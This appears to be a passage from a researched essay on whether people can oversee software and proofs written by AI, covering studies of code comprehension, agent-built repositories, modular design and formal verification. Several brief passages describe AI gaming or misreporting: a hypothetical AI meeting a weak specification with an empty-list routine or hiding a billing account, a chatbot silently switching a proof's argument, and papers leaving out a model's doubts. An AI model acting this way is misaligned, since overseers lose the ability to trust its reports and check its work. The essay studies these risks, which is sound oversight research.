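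The results make sense if people first lose their understanding of why the code is the way it is. A student can work out from a snippet what will happen if a name changes, but it is harder to work out why the snippet is there. Another experiment found a similar pattern, according to *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. In it, 69 people each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about their code. The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. The difference was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why they had implemented something in a certain way, and not for questions about where the code did something.

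The evidence that using an agent reduces people's foresight is weaker than the evidence that it reduces their understanding more broadly. Still, someone who can't recognise their own code is unlikely to notice when it contains something they never asked for. One student's agent added styling to the board that wasn't part of the task, and another student complained that the agent changed things in unexpected places. These additions were harmless and probably visible on the page, but a hidden account in a billing system would be harmful and would not show on the page.

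The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, to their programs without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: agent users started from better programs but understood them less. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because nobody assigned students to understand their code more or less, and those who understood it better may just have been better programmers.

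Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions overall, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. But the first group already knew more about web programming. Most of the agent's users gave it little guidance. In 79% of their prompts, they copied requirements from the task description, which left nearly all the design choices to the AI.

### Whether people learn to check

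An overseer can inspect a program they didn't write if they know enough about the tools it uses. People normally gain that knowledge by writing programs, so if AI writes the programs instead, people could become less able to inspect future systems too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

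All the developers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Two Anthropic researchers ran the trial, and according to the company's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that could have been chance.

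The groups differed most on questions about finding faults and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The small gap in reading is mildly reassuring for oversight, but an overseer also has to see where the code is wrong.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who wrote the code themselves and asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may have learned more whichever approach they took.

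Researchers struggled even to find people who would work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly for the same reason. If some people use AI even when they are paid not to, employers who want staff to stay in practice may also struggle to get them to work without it.

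*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 novices programming in C, who performed better with ChatGPT but retained less. All these experiments used small new programs, and the one most like a real workplace found almost no difference.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students the code for an online shop, about 250 files, and asked them to add customer registration, which meant changing at least five files in different parts of the system. Eleven of the students could use ChatGPT. All the students then drew a diagram of how the relevant parts fitted together and answered detailed questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students with AI averaged 0.59 and those without it 0.62.

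With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.25 to a gain of about 0.19. The difference Shen and Tamkin found falls within that range, so the two results don't contradict each other. The effect may also really be smaller here, because the students were changing a system that other people had built. Even those who worked without AI had written only a few of the connections themselves, so they had no maker's knowledge of most of the system either.

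Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide a large difference between students. They sorted the students by how much they relied on AI, and the eight they called "AI-steered" had an average comprehension score of 0.36, about half that of the others. This gap is weak evidence against relying on AI, because three of the eight had no access to AI during the task. The researchers also used the students' diagrams and evident confusion to decide who belonged in the group, so its members were bound to score badly on comprehension. The results do show that some people understand very little of a system they are changing, with or without AI.

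### From a single session to a working team

These experiments are supposed to support the premise that people foresee less of what an AI built than the AI does. They compare people who wrote code with people who had AI write it, and the second group usually knows less about the result. That makes the premise more likely, but none of the experiments put the same questions to an AI, so they don't measure how far people are behind it. An AI that forgets its reasons between sessions might also struggle to say what a snippet was for.

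When AI writes a team's code, most of the team understands it no less than before, because they wouldn't have written it anyway. Suppose ten engineers share responsibility for a program. If one of them wrote it, the scores from Oertel and colleagues suggest that this engineer would find 88.5% of the planted errors and the other nine would each find 66.9%, for an average of 69.1%. If the engineer generated it with a chatbot instead, their own score would fall to 80%, but the team's average would fall only to 68.2%. The drop in the author's score matters if the team relies on asking whoever knows the code, as most teams do, and it matters less if the author was about to leave the company.

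The loss could be much larger for real systems. The students' game scripts were only about 100 lines long, and Oertel and colleagues used single-function programs. Nobody in these experiments returned to their code after six months or had to understand how it would interact with many other programs. The loss could also be smaller, because professionals who will have to fix a system when it fails have a better reason to understand it than students earning course credit.

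The AI models were also weak by current standards. They included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen3 that ran on the researchers' own computer. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could reduce people's understanding of the code, because they learn something from correcting a model's mistakes and would have fewer to correct. It could also improve their understanding, because the code might look more like what they expected.

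Unlike the experiments, the study by He and colleagues followed professional developers at scale and over a long period, but it did not quiz them on the code. Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough idea of where the risk is. By April 2026, about 32% of the firm's pull requests were getting no human review. If AI had written 90% of those, as it had of pull requests in general, then for about 29% of all changes the only person likely to know anything about the code was the one who had asked for it. At the start of 2024, about 11% of changes had no human reviewer, and the one person who knew the code had nearly always written it.

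## Why designed systems may be easier for anyone to inspect

A company can merge code that nobody has reviewed and still understand it when it matters. If the billing system charges somebody twice, and an engineer who has never seen the code finds the cause in ten minutes, the missing review did little harm. The case against a growing gap starts from this possibility. In the earlier model, the foresight gap shrinks if people trail AI by less on the systems it builds than on what those systems replace, some of which is very hard to understand.

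Nobody designed rivers to be understood. A river's bends serve no purpose, so they have no names that explain one. Any survey of the riverbed leaves something out, and a hydrologist can't rerun a past March with more snow to see how the flow would change.

A billing system is divided into parts with names like "issue refund". Each part has an interface, a short list of what other parts can make it do. The computer follows the same code that the inspector reads. An inspector who isn't sure what the code does can start a spare copy of the system, set its clock to 31 January, cancel a membership and see what happens. All this is equally true when an AI built the system, and it helps a stranger more than the maker because the maker has less need of the labels.

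### How modules cut down the reading

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gives the classic account of why some complex systems are easier to understand than others. He describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let a lot through. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room will nearly even out in a few hours, though the rooms will still differ from one another. After a few days, the whole building will be at one temperature. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

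Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only in aggregate. A room is therefore affected by the average temperature of the room next door, not by which cubicle in it was warm. Software can have the same property. The part of a billing system that sends invoices needs the amount a member owes, but not the steps another part used to calculate it.

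Dividing a system into modules can reduce how much an inspector has to read. Suppose a billing system consists of 100 functions (small named pieces of code), and an inspector has to check every pair in case one interferes with the other. That makes 4,950 pairs. If the designer sorts the functions into ten modules of ten, which affect each other only through their interfaces, the inspector checks 45 pairs of functions within each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 pairs in total. In a larger system, the designer can group the modules in tens as well.

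| Functions | Pairs to check without modules | Pairs to check with groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995 |

A system ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much checking without modules, but only about ten times as much with them. Modules also make reviewing a single change much less work. Changing one of the 100 functions could affect the 99 others in the unstructured version, but only the nine others in its module in the modular version, plus the nine other modules if the change alters the interface.

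Modules mostly reduce the competence advantage. They let an inspector ignore most of a program, which probably helps people more than it helps an AI, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Names and stated purposes reduce the authorship advantage, because they give the inspector some of the designer's reasons.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature too, and gave molecules as an example. He also suspected that the world might look nearly decomposable partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't. A designer can add labeled boundaries and tools that reject any code that crosses them, but many designers don't. Konrad Hinsen writes in a blog post that the architecture Simon described is not common in software, and that today's development tools don't seem to support it.

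### A maker who forgets

AI systems may have a stronger reason to bother than people do. Simon tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down a half-finished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, so a phone call costs only a few minutes' work. If there is a one in a hundred chance of a call while either man is adding a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which would still ruin him.)

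When its session ends, an AI agent loses whatever it hasn't written down. An agent working on a large system therefore needs to build it from finished units that hold together without the agent, and to record why they are designed as they are.

Human programmers can often manage without a design record. The experts on Naur's factory-monitoring system relied on little beyond their own knowledge and the annotated code. But an AI that forgets its earlier work has to figure out the same things again each time, at its owner's expense, unless somebody has written them down. The owner therefore has a financial reason to keep a design record, which a human inspector can also read.

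### A million lines that nobody typed

The fullest account of a team acting on this incentive is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), from OpenAI. In late August 2025, three engineers started with an empty repository (the store for a project's files) and a rule that no person would write any code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for running it. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. The team, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

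Engineers described tasks, and Codex wrote and reviewed the changes. It then got reviews from other agents and revised each change until they approved it. People could review changes but didn't have to, and the agents often merged their own work. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep.

This repository seems hard for a human to oversee. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year to read the code once. Lopopolo also writes that the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", and that code doesn't have to match human taste if it is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of the agent.

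Making the repository legible to Codex mostly meant doing what a careful human team would do. Codex had access only to what was in the repository. If the engineers agreed on a design in a chat, that agreement was as unavailable to Codex as to somebody who joined the company three months later, so they put such agreements in the repository. They first tried one huge instruction file, but it left Codex less room for the task, quickly went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents.

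For complicated work, the agents keep a plan next to the code, with a log of progress and decisions. A log like this could record facts that a finished design normally doesn't show, such as the campsite that ruled out opening the dam's gates at 38 metres. Automated checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and another agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

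The team was just as strict about structure. Each area of the product has six layers, and code in one layer can depend on the others in only one direction. This rule allows at most 15 of the 30 possible one-way links between layers, and automated tests reject any change that breaks it. The engineers also preferred technology that programmers call "boring", because it changes little and appears often in models' training data. Human newcomers are also more likely to know it. Sometimes the engineers had Codex write a small tool from scratch to avoid depending on an outside one that was hard to inspect.

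This is good evidence that accommodating an AI's limited memory can produce the records and structure that people need. It is weaker evidence that people understand the result, because nobody tested the engineers as Balepur and colleagues tested students. In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler adds that the team's measures all concern how tidy and maintainable the code is, and that the team doesn't explain how anyone verified that the product did what it should.

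The records are also limited, because the reasons in them are much harder to check than the descriptions of what the system does. An agent can compare the sentence "the system retries a payment three times" with the code and correct whichever is wrong. But if the maker recorded that the retries were added because banks drop connections at night, the code will look the same whether or not that was the reason. A decision log is the maker's own account, and the maker chooses how much to include.

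Keeping the code tidy also took work. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday clearing up what they called "AI slop". They later turned their preferences into rules and had agents do the cleaning. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will stay over several years. Böckeler thinks people gained trust in the system by restricting what the agent was allowed to build. If so, AI-written code won't automatically be legible to people, and a company in more of a hurry could skip the work of making it legible.

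### What is easy for a machine to read

OpenAI's team found that one set of habits suited both human and machine readers. That could be a coincidence, and a format made only for machines might still be cheaper. *Beyond Human-Readable* (Ustynov, 2026) tested this on logs, the records that programs keep of events as they run. Ustynov wrote 200 events from half an hour at an imaginary online shop in several formats. One format described a failed payment in an ordinary sentence, while another used a row of abbreviations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the same five questions about each version, in a fresh session each time. The table gives the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that users pay for.

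| Format | Tokens in the log | Tokens in the session | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 8,072 | 18,900 | 1 min 36 s |
| Full names in a fixed layout | 7,106 | 24,000 | 5 min 24 s |
| Abbreviations | 6,695 | 31,600 | 7 min |
| Abbreviations and a decoding tool | same log | 28,300 | 4 min 5 s |

The model got every answer right in every format. Abbreviating the log made it 17% smaller but raised total tokens by 67%, which Ustynov attributes to the model having to work out what the codes meant.

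The test was small, with one model, 200 events and one session per format, and the model only had to find facts in the log. The second row also doesn't fit Ustynov's explanation well. That format kept the full names, yet the model used 27% more tokens than with sentences and took over three times as long. Either sentences help for some further reason, or single sessions vary so much that part of the 67% is due to chance. Ustynov also expects compression to be worthwhile once a log is too big for the model to read at once.

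In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had AI rewrite 5,000 Python files. The rewritten code was more likely to behave as before if the original scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to understand. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and fix 465 AI-written pull requests, using each of three models in turn. Each extra point on CodeHealth's ten-point scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, which adds up to 22% to 35% fewer for a typical healthy change than for a typical unhealthy one. Both teams include employees of CodeScene, the company behind the score.

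The saving disappeared when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues accounted for file length, so they may mostly have found that long files take more resources to work in. This matters because Ustynov expects the best file length to differ for people and machines. People split programs into small files to keep each one manageable. An agent has to open each file separately, and Ustynov estimates that it would use at least twice as many tokens to read 15 small files as to read one 800-line file with the same logic. But an agent that needs only one of the 15 would use fewer tokens by not reading the rest. Nobody has yet given agents the same program in both forms to find out which effect is larger.

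In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared the readability of code written by AI and by people. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, wrote Python functions for 2,735 tasks that people had solved before 2022. An automatic scorer preferred the AI's version in 57% of the tasks from open-source projects and 51% of those from programming contests. Overall, the AI and human versions were about equally readable.

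The human and AI code scored equally but had different faults. Among the less readable examples, people had more often left out comments or mixed their styles, while AI had overcomplicated the code and added comments that repeated it. Such comments don't explain the maker's reasons to an inspector. The scores are also rough, since the scorer agreed with people's ratings only about three quarters of the time in tests on 360 pieces of code.

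### A rule that engineers wanted to read

A computer search can produce a design that nobody understands, as it did with Thompson's circuit, but the people who set up the search can choose what form its results take. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had used the rule for more than a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The announcement describes the code's readability as an advantage because it lets people debug the code and predict what it will do.

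Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, explained in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* why Google's engineers preferred a piece of code to a neural network trained to assign the jobs directly. The network might have done better, but the engineers wouldn't have known how to debug it if something broke.

As with the shapes on the Princeton radio chips, no designer privately knows why the rule works, so anyone who can read it starts without a disadvantage. A reader may even learn more from it than the designer did. Kohli recalls that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg studied a program that an earlier system, FunSearch, had found for a mathematical problem, and noticed symmetries in the problem that nobody had recognised before.

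Google doesn't always insist on designs that make sense to people. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. The difference may be how completely engineers can specify what they want. They can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit must compute, and Google DeepMind had already required an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit change to pass strict checks that the circuit still did the same calculation. It is much harder to list everything a good data centre schedule must do, so engineers want to see how the scheduling rule works. If so, demand for readable designs will last longest where nobody can write a complete specification.

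### Longer memories and new languages

The incentive to write things down depends on the AI forgetting. A future agent that remembered everything from its eight months on a billing system would not need the map or the decision log, and its owner would see them as overhead. Human teams have often skipped such records, as OpenAI's engineers did when they settled designs in chats. An agent with a long memory would have the same private understanding as Naur's group A, and its authorship advantage could grow.

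A company that runs hundreds of agents would still need a way for them to share what they know, and it would want to be able to replace one model with another. The effect on overseers depends on how the agents store this shared knowledge. If they store it as text, it also serves as a design record, probably a fuller one than any team of people has kept. If they instead pass each other the numbers they compute internally, the record may be useful only to models of the same kind.

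Greater ability could weaken the incentive too. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues mention a hypothesis that mid-range models benefit from clean code while the strongest models do not. Their experiment measured cost, not how well the agents did the job, so it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

An AI developer could also give its agents a language that people don't read at all, but the new languages researchers have proposed so far are meant for people to read too. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) presents a language that keeps a prose explanation, the code and its tests together in one file. It follows the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held, against Naur, that good prose can convey the theory of a program. Burke has not yet tested whether the language helps either people or AI agents.

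In *Agent-Native by Design*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) tested Jac, an extension of Python for building applications that use language models. They had two coding agents build the same five applications in Jac and with OpenAI's standard toolkit. The agents used about half as many tokens with Jac. In versions that experts wrote, Jac also cut the code that connects an application to its models to between about a half and a ninth of its former length. In this case, a language that reduced agents' token use also left people with less code to read.

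These languages stay close to what people know because models learned to program from human code and, Ustynov warns, may do worse with styles they have rarely seen. Ustynov also cites an observation that models use more tokens for "fn", Rust's abbreviation of "function", than for the full word. But this only reflects what models have read so far. A developer could have its models write a vast amount of code in a new language and then train their successors on it. The agreement between what suits people and what suits today's models looks solid, but it depends on how those models were trained.

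### When readable parts don't make a readable whole

Ye and colleagues scored functions of 5 to 100 lines, one at a time. They found no cases where parts of a program depended too heavily on each other, because, they explain, nobody can see such a fault in a single function. But how much effort modules save depends entirely on how the parts fit together.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, come closer to testing this. They took real projects, deleted the contents of certain functions and had an AI agent rewrite them. Both the new version and the human original passed the existing tests. The same agent then tried to fix a bug or add a feature in each version. Across four models and four collections of tasks, the agent succeeded less often with the AI-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases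 the agent succeeded with only one version, and in 64% of those cases it was the human one.

The best clues to the difference were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Standard measures of complexity and length mostly did not explain it.

The experiment is biased towards human code, partly because the models had probably seen some of these public projects in training. The final tests also came from the human projects, so code that handled errors in a different but sensible way could fail them. The agents ran each task only once, and because no people took part, the result doesn't show that people would struggle in the same places. It does show that two versions of a function can look equally good and pass the same tests but still differ in ways that matter to whoever builds on them.

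Input checks and error handling affect how parts of a system work together. For example, one function in the billing system might look up how much a member should get back, and return zero if it can't find the member. Another might close a complaint when the amount is zero, because then the company owes nothing. Both functions are short and sensibly named, and a reviewer would probably approve either one. Together, they would close the complaints of every member whose record has gone missing.

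The interface between these functions is a single number, which doesn't show that zero has two meanings. In the example with 100 functions, sorting them into modules let the inspector skip 4,500 pairs of functions in different modules and check 45 pairs of interfaces instead. If the interfaces leave out something that matters, the inspector also needs to check some of those 4,500 pairs but doesn't know which.

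Social systems may be even harder to divide into separate parts. *Complex systems* (2011), a post on a social science blog, argues against Simon that a business lobby can influence both a government department and a healthcare company's strategy, so it doesn't belong inside either system. A later post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), calls Simon's view of social complexity significantly incomplete compared with how complexity theorists now think.

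Strict rules about structure catch some of these problems. The tests in OpenAI's repository would reject a function that called another function in a forbidden layer. But they would accept the two refund functions if each follows the layer rules. To find that fault, somebody has to trace one missing member's refund through both functions, or specify what must happen to every refund and check the whole system against that specification.

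## Checking a design one did not make

Someone can catch the fault in those two functions by checking the billing system against a rule that every refund must follow, without knowing why an AI wrote either function. If overseers could check everything that matters this way, they would not need the designer's private knowledge.

Christiano described a harder case in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. But if they refuse, they end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

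A policy of refusal may not last, either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may work very well, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build AI systems that do it. Blind approval is tolerable for designs that people can try on a small scale and undo. An operator can run an accelerator at low power first, but can't test a dam against a once-in-a-century storm.

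The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because an overseer doesn't need to follow the AI's argument if they have a good reason to believe that the accelerator will reach the intended energy and that its radiation will stay within the limits. That reason could be a machine-checked proof or the judgement of other AI systems.

### A sorting routine with a gap in its specification

Suppose a gym chain wants its billing system to list the amounts that members owe, from smallest to largest, and an AI writes the routine. The overseer specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. For the input 30, 10, 20, the output 10, 20, 30 meets this specification, but so do 1, 2, 3 and an empty list. The AI could therefore write a routine that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification.

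The overseer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each appearing exactly as often. This requirement is also easy to get wrong. If the specification requires only that the output be as long as the input and include every number that appears in the input, it allows 10, 20, 20 as the output for 10, 10, 20.

The AI now submits a routine that takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in a growing list. To prove that the routine works, the AI claims that after any number k of insertions, the list is in order and contains exactly the first k numbers of the input. This is true at the start, when k is 0 and the list is empty. If it is true after k insertions, it is still true after the next one, because the routine puts the new number after all the smaller ones and before all the larger ones, and removes nothing. So it is true at the end, however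 long the input was.

A person could check this proof but doesn't have to. In languages such as Dafny and Lean, the AI writes the proof in a form that a program can check, and the program rejects it if any step is invalid. Unlike tests, the proof covers every possible list.

For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets the corrected specification. Anyone who reads the specification therefore knows as much about the output as the AI that wrote the routine, even without reading the code. Having written the routine no longer gives the AI an advantage on anything the specification covers.

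The AI keeps its full advantage on everything the specification leaves out, such as how long the routine takes, how much memory it uses, and whether it also sends a copy of the list to somebody. The AI may know these things when a reader of the specification does not.

Proof can still rule out some secrets that an inspector might never find. An overseer who worries about an account whose charges never appear on any report can, without knowing where in the code it might be, require that the charges on the monthly report add up to all the money the system took, and accept only code that comes with a proof of this. But the overseer has to think of the requirement, and the proof covers only what the system does with the information it receives. One can prove that the dam's gates open when the gauge reads 40 metres, but not that the gauge is right, and in Christiano's story machines had built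 the sensors too.

A specification can help even if it doesn't cover everything. In the earlier model, which used invented numbers, people foresaw 50% of what AI-built systems do but needed to foresee 70% to stop the gap from growing. If they read a proved specification that covers 40% of the important consequences, and foresee half of the rest, they reach 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). However, the specification could still omit the consequences that matter most.

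### How much verified software AI can write

Formal proof has been rare in software because it takes so much expert work, and AI is reducing that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. These figures can't be used to rank the languages because the three sets of tasks were partly different. Most tasks required a single function.

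Progress is clearer on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with the hints needed for a proof removed. At its release, the best model restored enough hints for 68% of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that in a later round the best single model succeeded on about 89% of the programs, and at least one model succeeded on about 96%. The AxDafny system later reached 92.7% on its own.

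*AxDafny* (2026) also illustrates that a program can be proved correct without being shown to run within time and memory limits. The system produced proved solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated these into Python and ran the contest's own tests, only 6 passed. Another 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The translation may have slowed some of them down.

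In these experiments, the models didn't choose what to prove on the main tasks. The results are worse when AI also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it simple Python tasks. On one set, the proof checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no condition on what they should return. The checker had confirmed other properties, such as that the program would finish. The 99.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of whether the programs were correct. The result is also weak evidence about what the model could do, because the system's instructions didn't require more.

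A specification can also include a condition that is too weak. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the proof still succeeds. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that always ties the proof to a separately written specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its proved programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though faulty tests or translation may explain some of the failures.

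Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, and AI now writes Lean proofs of famous theorems that run to hundreds of files. The bottleneck will probably soon shift from finding a proof to deciding what to prove. If an overseer leaves that decision to the AI that made the design, the AI regains most of the advantage it had as the author. The specification therefore has to be short and clear enough for people to read, and they have to read it.

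### Proofs that hardly anyone understands

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central question about the limits of computers. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which you give each of many points one of k colours. Each rule links two points, and once you have coloured one of them, exactly one colour for the other satisfies the rule. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour on one point and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which the best colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Quanta Magazine's *First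 Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that, as a consequence, a single standard technique does as well as any fast method can on a whole family of problems.

The proof comes with 475 files of Lean code. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), these files also prove several older theorems that the argument relies on. Someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true can run the checker on the files without reading most of them. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier OpenAI release. This is the same problem as with sorting, except that experts have discussed this statement for years.

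People can't confirm a proof if they can't see the statement it proves. OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics that mathematicians had never made rigorous. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) criticized the announcement for not explaining what "existence" meant.

Understanding the Unique Games proof takes far more work than checking it. Xie traces its central new idea to a way of adding random noise to a puzzle. The noise hardly ever changes an honest solution's answers, but it is strong enough for an existing theorem to deal with the dishonest ones. In 2018, researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't fit them into a full proof. The AI kept the simple test and changed the noise. The paper doesn't discuss how the result fits with a known algorithm that solves such puzzles faster than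 expected, which is an obvious question for a specialist. Xie answers that the proof's constructions are so enormous that the algorithm has no advantage on them.

Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct contains none of this, and a mathematician needs it to use the idea elsewhere. Xie took a lemma that another paper in the release had used for circuits three layers deep, and obtained a new result for circuits of any fixed depth. An engineer who has to change a billing system that has been proved correct is in a similar position, because the engineer can't get from the proof the understanding that Naur's group B lacked.

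STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made authors' understanding of their work a separate requirement for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it, and then can't answer questions about their own paper. Each submission therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but a human author has to present, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

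The rule adds a manageable amount of work for the committee. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. If three of the committee's 99 members watched each video, each member would spend 17 to 25 hours watching, much less time than they would need to read the papers. However, a prepared talk is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to unexpected questions, and it is too early to know how well the rule works. The rule also requires only one person to understand each paper, while many software teams today have more than one person who understands their code.

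A machine sometimes checks a different argument from the one people understand. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper and the Lean code for another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the code proves the theorem by a partly different route. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the code requires five. They argue that the code therefore doesn't verify the paper's argument, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

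One of their small examples shows how this happens. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the checker accepted it. A reader who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have gone on believing the faulty proof. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

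The papers can also leave out the model's doubts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning with some of the papers, and Xie found doubts there that the papers omit. According to the summary for a paper on charged particles, a cited theorem isn't enough to establish certain estimates, but the paper presents them as proved. The paper's Lean code covers that step, so the omission needn't worry anyone who relies on the code, but somebody who reads only the paper wouldn't know to check that step most carefully.

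### Whether checking is easier than making

These proofs seem to support the common belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In a 2022 list of disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, Christiano wrote that checking is much easier than making in virtually every field of research and development. An airline can tell whether a plane meets its needs without being able to design one. If this holds for AI's designs too, people can oversee systems that are much better designers than they are.

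Having many checkers also helps. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that many mathematicians would love to find an error in OpenAI's October release. Few errors have turned up so far. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers, all from a group without Lean proofs.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued the opposite in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. People come to believe that checking is easier from puzzles such as Sudoku, which belong to a class of problems that computer scientists defined by how easy their solutions are to check. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, for instance, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Checking is also much harder than generating for the one-way function in jessicat's example.

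The same is true of security. A designer can keep a hidden account out of a billing system simply by not adding one, but an inspector has to rule it out everywhere in the system. And the airline in the argument for easy checking has a lot of help as a buyer, because it relies on decades of crash investigations, on regulators and on engineers who do know how to design planes.

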